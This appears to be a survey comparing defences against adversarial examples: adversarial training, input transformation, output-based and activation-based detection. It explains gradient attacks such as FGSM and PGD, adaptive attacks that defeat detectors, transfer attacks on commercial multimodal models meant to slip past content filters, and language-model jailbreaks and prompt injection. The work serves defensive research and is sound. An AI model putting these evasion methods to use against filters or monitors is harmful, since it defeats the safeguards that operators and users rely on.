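# Defences against adversarial examples: adversarial training, input modification and output-based detection compared

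## What is an adversarial example, and what can an attacker know and do?

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered, usually only slightly, so that a machine-learning model gives a wrong or unwanted output. A well-known example is a photograph of a panda that an image classifier labels a gibbon after a change too faint for a person to notice. Other examples are a malicious program edited until a malware scanner passes it and a spam email reworded until it reaches the inbox. Developers have tried to defend models by training them differently, by altering each input before the model processes it, and by flagging inputs on which the model's output is unstable. More recently, they have monitored the numbers inside the network. Judging any of these defences requires knowing how attackers find such inputs and what it is fair to assume they know.

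The problem is older than deep learning. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, dates the earliest known work on it to 1988 and the first attacks on spam filters to 2004. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) coined the term "adversarial examples" in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. For every network and every image they tried, they found a near-identical image that the network got wrong. Battista Biggio and colleagues independently developed a similar method the same year.

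### Classifiers, losses and gradients

A classifier takes an input x, which is a list of numbers, and returns one of a fixed set of labels. For a grey-scale image the numbers are pixel intensities, usually scaled to run from 0 to 1. A neural network computes its answer in layers. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by a matrix of weights, adds a bias and applies a simple non-linear function. The results at the hidden layers, those between input and output, are the network's activations. At the end come the logits, one raw score per label, and a function called softmax turns these into output probabilities, which lie between 0 and 1 and sum to 1. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, write this as

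F(x) = softmax(Z(x)),  C(x) = the label i for which F(x)ᵢ is largest,

where Z(x) stands for the logits and C(x) for the label that the classifier returns. The weights and biases together are the model's parameters, θ.

Training adjusts the network's parameters θ to lower a loss L(θ, x, y), which is small when the network gives the correct label y a high probability and large when it does not. The gradient of the loss with respect to θ gives the direction in which to move each parameter. An attacker can instead hold θ fixed and take the gradient with respect to the input x. This gradient, written ∇ₓL, shows whether brightening each pixel slightly would raise or lower the loss, and how steeply. Backpropagation, which is also used in training, computes it efficiently.

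An untargeted attack succeeds if the classifier returns any wrong label, while a targeted attack succeeds only if it returns the label the attacker chose. Some targets are much easier to reach than others, so Carlini and Wagner report separate results for the easiest wrong label, the hardest, and one picked at random.

### Distances and budgets

Researchers require the altered input x′ to stay close to the original x, because an attacker who could change an image without limit could replace a cat with a dog, and a classifier that then answered "dog" would be correct. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) defines x′ as an adversarial example if the model misclassifies it and D(x, x′) ≤ ε, where D is a measure of distance and ε is the perturbation budget, the largest change the attacker may make.

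Most papers use one of three distances. The right-hand columns below show each applied to a 784-pixel image, the size of the handwritten digits in MNIST, a standard test set.

| Distance | What it measures | One pixel turned from black to white | Every pixel changed by 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| L∞ | The largest change to any single value | 1 | 0.1 |
| L2 | The square root of the sum of squared changes | 1 | 2.8 |
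| L0 | The number of values changed | 1 | 784 |

An L∞ budget lets an attacker change every pixel slightly, while an L0 budget lets them change a few pixels drastically. A common L∞ budget for photographs is 8/255, or eight steps on a 256-level brightness scale.

None of these distances measures what people see. Shifting a picture sideways by a few pixels can produce a large L2 distance, even though it makes little difference to a viewer. Carlini and colleagues concede that the small-distance setting is highly limited and matches real threats imperfectly. They defend using it because anyone can check the result, and because a model that fails against tiny changes will almost certainly fail against a less restricted attacker. However, withstanding tiny changes does not show that a model would withstand such an attacker. In malware detection, the altered program doesn't need to be close to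 the original, as long as it still does its damage.

### Why many small changes add up

A linear classifier shows how an invisible change can have a large effect. Suppose it has 100 input features, each with a weight of +0.1 or −0.1. It multiplies each feature by its weight, adds the products, and answers "yes" if the total is above zero. On one clean input the total is 0.5, so it answers "yes" by a fairly comfortable margin.

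The attacker shifts every feature by 0.06, down where the weight is positive and up where it is negative. Each shift lowers the score by 0.1 × 0.06 = 0.006, so all 100 together lower it by 0.6 to −0.1, and the answer changes to "no".

Random shifts of the same size mostly cancel, because about half raise the score and half lower it. The typical net movement is 0.006 × √100 = 0.06, a tenth of what the attacker achieved. Flipping the answer by chance would take a movement more than eight times the typical one.

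Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) generalise this in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. With n features, an average weight of size m and a shift of ε per feature, the crafted change moves the score by εmn, while random shifts move it by roughly εm√n. The crafted change therefore has about √n times the effect, and this ratio grows with the size of the input. For a 224 by 224 colour image, which has some 150,000 values, the ratio is nearly 390.

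Measurements on real networks show the same gap. On MNIST, Szegedy and colleagues reduced accuracy to 0% with crafted changes that had a root-mean-square size of about 0.06 per pixel. With random noise of size 1, accuracy was still 51%, even though the digits were hardly readable.

The linear account is less certain for deep networks. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that it applies to them too, because designers build such networks from nearly linear parts to make them easy to train. Measurements in *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) contradict a central assumption of that argument, because the networks were markedly less linear along the attack direction than along random ones. The 100-feature sum is therefore exact for linear models but only an intuition for deep ones. The attack that Goodfellow and colleagues derived from the linear account still works on deep networks.

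### Finding an attack with gradients

That attack is the fast gradient sign method, or FGSM:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, x, y))

The attacker computes the gradient once, keeps only its sign for each pixel, and moves every pixel by the full budget ε in the direction that raises the loss. On the 100-feature classifier, this produces exactly the shift described above. In 2014 Goodfellow and colleagues tried it with ε = 0.25 on a linear model that classified handwritten digits as 3 or 7, and the error rate rose from 1.6% to 99%. A stronger network, tested on all ten digits, misclassified 89.4% of the altered images, with an average confidence of 97.6% in those wrong answers.

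In a deep network the gradient changes as the input moves, so a single large stride can miss. Projected gradient descent, or PGD, takes many short ones:

xₜ₊₁ = Π( xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, xₜ, y)) )

The step size α is usually well below ε, and the attacker recomputes the gradient at each point xₜ. The projection Π resets any pixel that has changed by more than ε to the nearest value within the budget. The attacker usually starts at a random point within the budget, repeats the step until the loss stops rising, and then tries other starting points. FGSM is the special case of a single step of size ε from the original image. For a targeted attack, the attacker lowers the loss for the chosen label instead of raising the loss for the true one.

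In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points around each of several images. The runs ended in many different places, but at very similar losses and without outliers. Mądry and colleagues conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone would do much better. The conjecture has held up well enough to make PGD the usual test of robustness, but the test works only when the gradients are informative. Some defences make them uninformative, so PGD fails even though the model may not be robust. FGSM is weaker than PGD, and Carlini and colleagues advise against ever using it as the only test.

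Another family of attacks searches for the smallest change that produces the wrong label, rather than fixing ε and maximising the loss. These attacks minimise the distance from the original input plus a penalty that applies until the model gives the wrong label. Carlini and Wagner's attack is the best known. Papers that use it tend to report the average distortion needed, whereas papers that use PGD report accuracy at a given ε.

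### The threat model

A threat model specifies what the attacker wants, knows and is allowed to change. Carlini and colleagues treat it as part of the defence because without one no experiment could prove the defence wrong.

An attack may be targeted or untargeted, and some errors matter more than others. The maker of a malware scanner, for example, cares much more about malicious files that pass as harmless than about attackers getting a harmless file blocked.

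Attackers differ in how much they know about the model. A white-box attacker has the architecture and parameters, and can run PGD directly. A black-box attacker can only send inputs and observe outputs. If the outputs include probabilities, the attacker can estimate the gradient by changing the input slightly and recording how the probabilities change. If the system returns only a final label, the attacker can use a slower method that starts from an image the model already gets wrong and moves along the boundary between labels towards the original image, discarding any step that restores the correct label. Neither method has to take many queries. NIST reports that recent methods typically need fewer than 1,000. Grey-box attackers fall between these extremes. For example, they may know the architecture but not the parameters.

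An attacker can even do without queries, because adversarial examples built against one model can also fool another. The attacker can therefore build them against their own model and send them to the target. *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025) assigns a separate level, "no-box", to an attacker with neither knowledge of the target nor direct access to it. In the first experiments on this transfer, Szegedy and colleagues found that between 2% and 87% of the digits crafted against one model also fooled another, depending on the pair of models.

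It has since become a practical threat. In *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples*, Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026) used a technique that dates from 2016 to attack commercial systems including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.2. They knew nothing of these systems' weights or architecture. They ran ordinary PGD against several copies of CLIP, a public model that relates images to text, and submitted the resulting images to the commercial systems, trying to make them mistake one person for another or accept images that a content filter should stop. Over hundreds of attempts, success rates ranged from 22% to 100% across six models.

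The permitted change is defined by a budget ε and the distance used to measure it. If a defence's designers claim robustness up to an L2 distance of 1.5, an attack at distance 3 may reveal something useful, but it does not refute their claim. Real criminals do not keep to such limits. NIST cites a study in which researchers examined 4,600 samples that a commercial phishing-page detector had marked as uncertain and found 100 adversarial examples. The attackers had cropped, masked or blurred images without using gradients.

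### Static and adaptive attacks

*Adversarial Example Defenses*, by He, Wei and colleagues, distinguishes a static adversary, who uses existing methods unaware of any defence, from an adaptive one, who knows the defence and designs the attack around it. This distinction is separate from how much the attacker knows about the model, since either adversary may have every parameter of the classifier. If the defence is a detector that flags suspicious inputs, a static attacker runs PGD on the classifier's loss alone, while an adaptive attacker adds a term for the detector to find an image that the classifier gets wrong and the detector does not flag.

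The difference in results can be large. Defensive distillation, proposed in the mid-2010s, retrained a network on the softened output probabilities of an earlier copy of itself. It cut the success rate of the attacks then in use from 95% to 0.5%, but Carlini and Wagner designed new attacks that succeeded on 100% of images. By 2020 most designers of defences were testing their work with adaptive attacks, but often not well enough. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, circumvented thirteen published defences whose designers had attempted such tests. No single strategy worked on all thirteen, and they concluded that nobody can automate the design of adaptive attacks.

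Security engineers have long assumed that the attacker knows the defence, because designs leak and replacing one is slow. Auguste Kerckhoffs, writing on military ciphers in 1883, argued that a system should stay secure even when everything about it except the key is public. Carlini and colleagues accept that a defender may keep something secret if it is easy to replace and an attacker cannot extract it through queries. Fresh random numbers drawn for each input qualify, but a fixed random vector added to every output does not, because an attacker can recover it by subtracting the expected output from the observed one. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), a study of defences that merely make gradients useless to the attacker, argues that a credible threat model should at least grant the attacker knowledge of the architecture and training algorithm, and allow queries.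 It also gives little credit for slowing the attacker down, since a model is no more robust if an attack takes ten seconds instead of one.

A defence that withstands a white-box attacker also withstands a black-box one, but withstanding a black-box attacker does not show that it would withstand a white-box one. Assuming a white-box attacker may still be too strict for some systems, such as a spam filter whose operator never publishes the model. Carlini and colleagues agree that such a filter calls for a different evaluation from one meant to establish worst-case behaviour. Any defence should at least resist attackers who do not know it exists, and Carlini and colleagues see no justification for studying them.

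### Measures

Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered inputs that a model classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is the share that it still classifies correctly under the strongest attack tried within the budget. Ideally one would check every permitted x′ for every input, but there are far too many, so a published figure is an upper bound that a better attack can lower. Random trials are no substitute. If a system fails once in a billion cases, a million random tests have a chance of just under 0.1% of exposing it. (A proof that no permitted change alters the answer, known as a certificate, gives a bound from below.)

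An image counts towards robust accuracy only if every attack fails on it. If one attack defeats half the images and a second defeats the other half, robust accuracy is 0%, though it would be 50% if measured with either attack alone.

Attack success rate is the share of attacks that reach their goal, so it depends on which attacks are counted. For image classifiers, researchers often count only attacks on images that the model originally classified correctly. If clean accuracy is 90% and attacks succeed on 40% of those images, robust accuracy is 0.9 × 0.6, or 54%. Elsewhere, the rate may be measured per attempt or per goal, with many attempts allowed for each goal. An attack that works on 1% of independent attempts has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 attempts.

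Two more numbers describe a defence that flags inputs: the detection rate, which is the share of attacks flagged, and the false positive rate, which is the share of legitimate inputs flagged by mistake. Lowering the alarm threshold raises both, so a detection rate means little without the false positive rate. Carlini and colleagues recommend plotting the whole trade-off as an ROC curve. Where attacks are rare, even a small false positive rate can make most alarms false. Given a million legitimate inputs and 100 attacks, a detector with a 90% detection rate and a 1% false positive rate raises 10,090 alarms, of which 90 are real.

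### What changes with language models

Language models read text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. An attacker can make a pixel 0.01 brighter, but there is no token 0.01 of the way from "cat" to "dog". Gradients still exist with respect to the lists of numbers that represent tokens inside the model, but a step along such a gradient usually lands between tokens, and rounding to a real one can undo the gain. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) reported that GCG, a well-known method, takes 500 steps of 512 queries each, or 256,000 queries, to optimise a 20-token suffix. They judged gradient attacks on text still unreliable and recommended searching over wordings directly.

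There is also no natural perturbation budget. The main attacks here are jailbreaks, in which a user gets the model to break its rules, and prompt injections, in which instructions hidden in a web page or other third-party text redirect it. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) explain in *Position* why no small distance bounds these attacks. Closeness to the original matters for images because labelling a cat as a dog is an error only if the picture still shows a cat. Usable instructions for a weapon, however, are harmful whatever prompt produced them. The attacker may therefore write at any length, invent a role-play or spread the request over a long conversation, and no one can rank defences by the ε they withstand.

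Whether an attack on a language model has succeeded is also a matter of judgement. A wrong label is obvious, but someone has to decide whether a paragraph is harmful, and researchers mostly use another language model to do this. Rando and colleagues describe several problems with these judges. Many count any answer that is not a refusal as a successful attack, even if the answer is harmless. A defence whose filter resembles the judge can score almost perfectly and still let through whatever the judge misses. Because of such errors, attack success rates obtained with different judges are hard to compare.

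An algorithm such as PGD needs little compute and beats any human at attacking image classifiers. But Rando et al. and Nasr et al. both found that skilled people working by trial and error still outdid the automated methods of 2025 at attacking language models. A serious test of a text defence therefore has to include human attackers, who are expensive and vary in skill.

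## Where can a defence intervene, and what does each kind assume about the attacker?

Suppose a website uses an image classifier to check uploaded photographs. The site may first transform a photograph x, for instance by compressing it, which gives T(x). The network then computes activations hₗ(x) at each layer l and output probabilities F(x). Finally, a decision rule either accepts the most probable label or refuses to answer and sends the photograph to a person. A defender can intervene at any of these points, or earlier, when training sets the parameters θ.

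Adversarial training acts at that early stage. The developer generates attacks against the model during training and adjusts θ so that the model classifies them correctly. The finished system runs the same way as an undefended one. Input modification leaves θ alone and gives the network T(x) instead of x for every photograph, because the site's operator does not know which ones are attacks. Output-based detection computes the output at least twice, under slightly different conditions, and withholds the answer if the results differ too much. Activation monitoring checks hₗ(x) as the network processes x and withholds the answer if the pattern looks unlike that of natural inputs.

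Liu, Du and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses*, write the aims of such defences as equations. In the notation used so far, with x′ the attacked version of x, y the true label and C* the retrained classifier, they come to:

- adversarial training: C\*(x′) = C\*(x) = y
- input modification: C(T(x′)) = C(x)
- detection of either kind: d(x′) = 1 and d(x) = 0, where d is the detector and 1 means "attacked"

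The equations for detection contain no label. A detector can therefore succeed even if the system never works out what the attacked picture shows.

| Defence | What it changes | When the cost falls | Corrects or rejects | What it assumes about the attacker | What would falsify the assumption |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | The model's parameters | Before deployment, and again for each new model | Corrects | The attacker makes only changes of a kind and size that the developer knew in advance | A successful attack that uses another kind of change, or a larger one |
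| Input modification | Every input | On every input | Corrects | The attack is fragile, or the attacker cannot optimise through the transformation | An adversarial example that still works after the transformation |
| Output-based detection | The decision rule, which now compares several outputs | On every input, as extra runs of the model | Rejects | Attacked inputs are less stable than natural ones, and the attacker has not optimised for stability | An adversarial example with a stable wrong answer, or natural inputs that are just as unstable |
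| Activation monitoring | The decision rule, which now also depends on hidden layers | Before deployment, to build the monitor, and on every input | Rejects | Attacked inputs produce unusual activations, and the attacker has not optimised for ordinary ones | An adversarial example whose activations look like those of natural inputs |

### How safe the assumptions are

A developer who uses adversarial training first picks a perturbation budget, such as an L∞ distance of 8/255, and then trains on attacks within it. Serban, Poll and Visser (2020), in *Adversarial Examples on Object Recognition*, judge that the method does well when developers can closely approximate the space of possible changes. However, their catalogue includes several attacks that rotate or shift the image instead of adding noise. Rotating a photograph by a few degrees can exceed the L∞ budget, and the training does not cover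 that case. A stronger attack within the budget lowers the model's robust accuracy without violating the developer's assumption about what the attacker would do.

Akhtar and Mian (2018), in *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision*, report that training against PGD also protected models against a range of other attacks, and that a second group confirmed this. The broader objection by Gao, Peng and colleagues (2025) in *From Pixels to Trajectory*, that defences that learn from known attacks are inherently weak against unseen ones, is therefore too sweeping for adversarial training. The developer mainly needs to know in advance which changes the attacker is permitted to make, rather than which algorithm the attacker will use to find them.

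An input modification defence can assume that the attack depends on fine detail that the transformation destroys, or that the attacker cannot compute useful gradients through T. On the first assumption, Akhtar and Mian describe experiments in which JPEG compression reversed much of the accuracy loss from FGSM, but also later work in which adversarial examples survived compression. The second assumption relies on T being random or including a step such as rounding, which has no useful gradient. Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) explain in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, the NIST taxonomy of attacks and defences, that an attacker can approximate the missing gradient or look for a change that works across many random transformations at once. The second assumption therefore holds only for attackers who do not know about the transformation or do not use these methods.

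Output-based detection needs both of its assumptions to hold. Attacked inputs may be unstable, because an attacker who looks for the smallest change that works will stop just past the boundary between two labels, where a slight nudge can restore the right label. But an attacker who can make a larger change can push the input further past the boundary. Gao and colleagues report this weakness in a detector called ADDITION, which adds noise to an image, removes it and checks whether the prediction has changed. It fails once the attacker's change is more than extremely small, even if people still cannot see it.

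Attackers can also manipulate activations. Serban and colleagues reproduce two nearly identical pictures of a car, one of which had been altered until its activations resembled those for a picture of a dog. An attacker who can produce a chosen pattern of activations may be able to produce one that the monitor accepts.

Designers have often left these assumptions unstated. *Adversarial Examples*, a catalogue by Serban, Poll and Visser (2018), lists a threat model for only three of 15 detectors and four of seven input transformations. Two years later, the same researchers wrote that most proposed defences give a false sense of security because they assume the attacker does not know the defence exists. Gao and colleagues are more explicit about their detector. They assume the attacker has white-box knowledge of the deployed model but no access to the older copies of it that the detector uses,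 and they lift that restriction in one set of tests.

### Correcting and rejecting

Whether a defence should correct a suspicious input or reject it depends on what the system can do after a rejection. The website can ask a person to look at the photograph. A self-driving car has to keep responding to the road even when its detector rejects an image, and Serban and colleagues note in their 2018 survey that some safety-critical applications cannot discard any input. For such systems, a detector is useful only with a fallback, such as a second sensor or an emergency stop.

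A drawback of correction, as Gao and colleagues point out, is that transforming every input doesn't reveal whether anyone attacked the system. The operator can't trace the attacker or block the account, so failed attempts have few consequences for the attacker.

The two kinds of defence are also measured differently. A robust accuracy of 60% is not equivalent to a detection rate of 60%, and neither figure alone is enough to determine which system would serve the website better.

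### Defences that straddle the families

Feature squeezing, which Weilin Xu, David Evans and Yanjun Qi published in 2018, is the best-known borderline case. It simplifies the image, for example by using fewer brightness levels or by smoothing neighbouring pixels, and runs the network on both versions. It then adds up the absolute differences between the two sets of output probabilities:

score = ‖F(x) − F(T(x))‖₁

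The score lies between 0 and 2. If the network gives "gibbon" 0.9 and "panda" 0.1 for the original image, but 0.2 and 0.8 for the simplified copy, the score is 0.7 + 0.7 = 1.4. The system flags any image whose score exceeds a threshold, which the defender chooses based on how many false positives to tolerate.

Feature squeezing alters the input but detects attacks by the change in the output. Serban and colleagues (2018) list it as detection and the reduction of brightness levels as input transformation, although the image processing can be identical. Gao and colleagues cite the feature-squeezing paper under both headings. The attacker's task is a better guide to how to classify it. If a site classifies only the simplified image, T(x′), the attacker only has to fool the network on that image. Against feature squeezing, the attacker needs a wrong answer on the original input, x′, and nearly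 the same probabilities on T(x′). Attackers face this same task in output-based detection, so feature squeezing belongs in that category.

Jonas and Evans, in *Enhancing Adversarial Example Defenses Using Internal Layers*, made the same comparison inside the network. They run the original and simplified images, measure the distance between the two sets of activations at each hidden layer, and average the distances. This raised the detection rate on FGSM attacks from 12% to 98%, with false positives under 5%, though they had not yet tested it against an adaptive attacker. The method counts as activation monitoring because it uses activations to detect attacks. But it also assumes that attacked inputs are unstable, an assumption that isn't necessary when monitoring a single run.

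The detector that Gao and colleagues propose keeps a copy of the model from each pass through the training data. It measures how far each copy's output lies from the final model's answer and checks whether the resulting curve looks like those of natural inputs. This is still output-based detection, but it varies the version of the model and leaves the input unchanged. It also assumes that the attacker does not have the older copies, since an attacker who has them can optimise against them too.

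Some detectors are adversarially trained. Jan Metzen and colleagues attached a small detector network to a classifier's hidden layers and trained it on attacks, including attacks by an adversary with access to both networks. The detector monitors activations, but like adversarial training, it relies on the developer having anticipated the attack. Its performance accordingly depended on the type of attack and the attack's settings, as well as on where in the network the detector sat, according to the 2018 survey by Serban and colleagues.

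Kathrin Grosse and colleagues gave the classifier an additional label for adversarial inputs. The developer has to retrain the model, which then rejects any input it gives that label. Gao and colleagues class this defence as a modification of the model, while Akhtar and Mian class it as detection. Although it rejects inputs, it is closer to adversarial training than to output-based detection because it does not compare outputs.

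MagNet learns what clean images look like, then both rejects inputs that lie far from them and moves the remaining inputs closer before classifying them. Randomised smoothing classifies many noisy copies of an input and takes the most common answer. Although it uses several outputs, it falls under input modification because it returns an answer instead of flagging the input.

### Rival divisions

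Akhtar and Mian sort defences by whether the defender has to change the network. They separate modified training or modified input, modified networks, and external models added to an unchanged network. Within the last two groups they distinguish a "complete defense", which recovers the right label, from "detection only". This helps someone who has bought a model and cannot retrain it. But it puts adversarial training and JPEG compression in one group because neither deals directly with the model, although adversarial training can change every parameter. The grouping doesn't show when the extra computation happens or what the attacker has to overcome. It also splits adversarial training, putting the basic method in the first group and the PGD version by Mądry and colleagues among modified networks. MagNet is listed under "detection only", although it also corrects many of its inputs.

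Other surveys divide defences into reactive and proactive, but they disagree about what the words mean. Serban and colleagues (2018) call compression reactive because it leaves the model unchanged, while Liu and colleagues call it proactive because it recovers the right answer. In older security writing, reactive defenders respond to attacks they have already seen, and proactive ones try to anticipate the next. Serban and colleagues observed in 2020 that nearly all work on small perturbations is reactive by that standard, because the threat is already known. They dropped the terms and used "guards" for defences placed in front of the model and "defenses by design" for those that alter it. These terms are clearer, but "guards" still covers both filters that silently correct inputs and detectors that refuse them.

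The 2018 version also had a class for obfuscation, meaning defences that hide gradients from the attacker. Defences in any family can do this, often without their designers intending it. Serban and colleagues found so much overlap with the other classes that they did not give obfuscation its own section.

Gao and colleagues come closest to the division in the table, separating changes to the model or its training, input transformation, and detection. Their detection group, however, includes methods that pose very different problems for an attacker. Feature squeezing compares outputs, NIC checks whether labels predicted from intermediate layers agree, and ContraNet rebuilds the image from its predicted label and compares the result with the original. Defeating one does not necessarily defeat the others. Some detectors in the group also need examples of attacks for training, whereas others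 learn only from clean inputs.

Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions*, make finer distinctions among monitors. They sort those that are separate from the model by whether they read its inputs, its internal representations or its outputs, which makes activation monitoring a separate category. Their scheme is of limited use for describing attackers because it covers mistakes of every kind, including those caused by fog or a faulty camera, which do not adapt to the monitor as an attacker can. It also counts a simple threshold on the model's confidence as output monitoring. Such a threshold does not measure change in output, and it would have missed many of the early FGSM examples, which networks mislabelled with high confidence.

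*Defenses in Adversarial Machine Learning* (Wu, Wei and colleagues, 2023) sorts defences by five stages of a model's life cycle, from pre-training to inference. The stage indicates who can use a defence. Only the developer can do adversarial training, but someone who controls only the incoming data can still filter or reject it. Detection and input modification both take place at inference, so the stage alone does not show whether a defence corrects the model's answer or refuses to give one.

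NIST's taxonomy, AI 100-2, mainly classifies attacks and lists defences under each. Against adversarial examples for classifiers, Vassilev and colleagues name three classes of defence that have proved resilient: adversarial training, randomised smoothing and formal verification, which computes certificates for an existing network. Because they chose these by track record, other forms of input modification have no class, and detection appears mainly as a line of work that attackers have defeated. For language models, the taxonomy instead groups defences by stage, development or deployment, and includes input modification in the form of paraphrasing a prompt or splitting it into different tokens.

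The March 2025 edition is still the latest final one. In November, NIST (2026) published a draft successor that focuses on agents, which are systems that carry out tasks for a user. NIST is taking comments on the draft until 18 December. According to Hamin's (2026) summary in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, the draft keeps the hierarchy based on types of learning, stages of attack, and the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge.

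The division into three families also has gaps. Formal verification checks a model without changing its answers, so it doesn't fit any of them, and neither do network designs chosen for their robustness. Activation monitoring needs its own row because it can reject an input even when the model's output is stable.

### Content filters and query monitoring

A content filter is a separate classifier that checks whether a text is harmful or contains an attack. It may check the user's prompt, the model's response or both, but it does not measure changes in the model's output. If someone plainly asks for instructions to build a weapon, a filter should flag the request, but output-based detection might miss it because the model may respond in the same way however the request is worded. A filter for harmful content should not flag the panda that a classifier labels a gibbon, because the picture is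 harmless, but output-based detection might catch it because the label may be unstable.

The published groupings blur this difference. Gao and colleagues include uGuard, which looks for explicit images on social networks, among detectors of adversarial examples. Vassilev and colleagues discuss language-model filters, keyword searches and monitoring based on a model's internals under one heading, detecting harmful interactions. They do identify a risk specific to language-model filters, that the filter may fail on the same inputs as the model it protects. Such a filter therefore assumes that the attacker cannot find one text that makes both fail.

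Some defenders watch a user's whole series of queries. Vassilev and colleagues list activity logs, bans and query limits, and Wu and colleagues describe "dynamic inference", in which the system adds randomness to its replies. These measures fit none of the three families. They assume that the attacker must query the target many times through accounts the operator can link, but an attacker can avoid this by working on a substitute model.

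## How does adversarial training work, and how much robustness does it buy?

Adversarial training makes one change to ordinary training. A developer normally looks for the parameters θ that make the average loss on the training examples as small as possible. Mądry and colleagues proposed minimising the average of the worst loss that an attacker could cause on each example:

minimise over θ:  E[ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

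Here E is the average over the examples (x, y), and S is the set of changes the attacker may make, such as every δ that alters no pixel value by more than 8/255. The attacker tries to solve the inner maximisation, while the developer tries to solve the outer minimisation. Mądry and colleagues trace the idea to statistical work that Abraham Wald published from 1939 onwards. The developer has to choose S before training, and this choice is much harder for text than for pixels.

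If the loss on an image is small even at the inner maximum, no permitted change can make the model misclassify that image. But PGD only approximates the maximum, so a low training loss is good evidence of robustness but doesn't guarantee it.

### One training step

Mądry and colleagues ran their main experiments on CIFAR-10, a set of 60,000 colour photographs, each 32 by 32 pixels, in ten classes such as cat, ship and truck. A single update of the model goes like this:

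1. Draw a batch of labelled images and move each one to a random point within the budget of 8/255.
2. Hold θ fixed and run seven PGD steps of size 2/255 on each image, to raise the loss as far as possible.
3. Hold the attacked images fixed, compute the gradient of their loss with respect to θ, and move θ slightly in the direction that lowers it.

The next batch faces a fresh attack, computed against the new θ.

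Step 3 computes the gradient with the attack held fixed, even though the worst attack depends on θ. Danskin's theorem shows that this gradient still gives a direction that lowers the worst-case loss, provided the loss is smooth and the attack is the true maximum. Neither condition quite holds for a neural network attacked with PGD, but Mądry and colleagues found that the loss on attacked images still fell steadily.

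They also found that the network has to be large. An ordinary classifier only needs a boundary that separates the training images, whereas a robust one needs a boundary that stays outside a small box around every image, which requires it to bend much more. When they trained small networks against PGD, some gave every image the same label, even though ordinary training made the same networks accurate.

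### What changes in the 100-feature classifier

For the linear classifier with 100 features and weights of ±0.1, the inner maximisation has an exact solution. The attacker can lower each feature's contribution by 0.06 times the absolute value of its weight, so for an input whose right answer is "yes",

worst-case score = clean score − 0.06 × (sum of absolute weights) = 0.5 − 0.06 × 10 = −0.1.

Training has to make this worst-case score positive. It can do so by relying on features whose evidence exceeds the 0.06 by which the attacker can move them. Shrinking all the weights equally would leave the score negative, since halving them gives 0.25 − 0.3 = −0.05. Suppose ten strong features each point towards "yes" by 0.32, and the other 90 by only 0.02. With weights of 0.1, the two groups contribute 0.32 and 0.18, giving the same clean score of 0.5. In the worst case, each weak feature contributes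 0.1 × (0.02 − 0.06) = −0.004 and each strong one 0.1 × (0.32 − 0.06) = +0.026. Adversarial training therefore pushes the weights on the 90 weak features towards zero. With those weights at zero, the clean score drops to 0.32, but the worst-case score rises to 0.32 − 0.06 × 1 = 0.26, so the classifier outputs "yes" whatever the attacker does within the budget.

The discarded features carried real evidence and supplied more than a third of the original score. On an input where the strong features point to the wrong class, the discarded ones might have corrected the answer. This is one way robustness can reduce clean accuracy. Training can also fail altogether. If all 100 features carried the same evidence, 0.05 each, the attacker could overturn every one, and no choice of weights would help.

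### Why the attack has to be inside the loop

Computing the attacks once, against the original classifier, and training on the stored results takes less computation, but in the example it leaves the classifier worse off than before. The stored attack moves each weak feature from 0.02 to −0.04 on this "yes" input, and in the opposite direction on a mirror-image "no" input. The weak features therefore reliably have the wrong sign in the stored data, and training reverses their weights. If the weights keep their size of 0.1, the new classifier gives the stored attack a score of 0.1 × (10 × 0.26 + 90 × 0.04) = 0.62. But its score on the clean input is only 0.14, and a fresh attack lowers that by 0.6 to −0.46, compared with a worst case of −0.1 before training.

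Training a network on attacks made against others like it has a similar weakness. Mądry and colleagues discuss a 2017 method that did this to protect against black-box attackers, but a white-box attacker running PGD could still reliably fool the trained network.

Adversarial training fails if the attack is too weak, even if the attack is recomputed at every step. FGSM is exact for a linear classifier, but in a deep network its single step reaches only one fairly predictable point. Mądry and colleagues found that networks trained on FGSM at a large ε overfitted to those points, did poorly on natural images and had no robustness to PGD. This is known as label leaking, because the attacker uses the true label to compute the change and the network can learn to infer the label from it. At a small ε, the loss is close enough to linear for FGSM to be a reasonable training attack.

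Partway through one-step training, accuracy against PGD may suddenly fall almost to zero while accuracy against FGSM climbs, which researchers call catastrophic overfitting. *SORA* (2026) reports a result that fits this pattern. A network trained with a fast method called MultiGrad classified 70.15% of images correctly under FGSM, but only 42.92% of unaltered images and 9.22% under a much stronger test. A model that does better on attacked images than on clean ones is probably using the attack's changes to the image to identify the correct class.

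One-step training can work if the developer prevents the collapse. On RobustBench, a public leaderboard of defended image classifiers, two fast methods from 2020 have robust accuracies of 43.21% and 43.93%, compared with 44.04% for the larger, original PGD-trained network of Mądry and colleagues.

### Robust overfitting and TRADES

Training against PGD avoids catastrophic overfitting but has a slower problem, which Huang, Chen and Lin (2026) describe as robust overfitting in *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training*. After a while, robust accuracy on new images starts to fall, even though the training loss keeps improving and clean accuracy holds steady. The model has learned to withstand attacks around its training images in a way that does not carry over to new ones.

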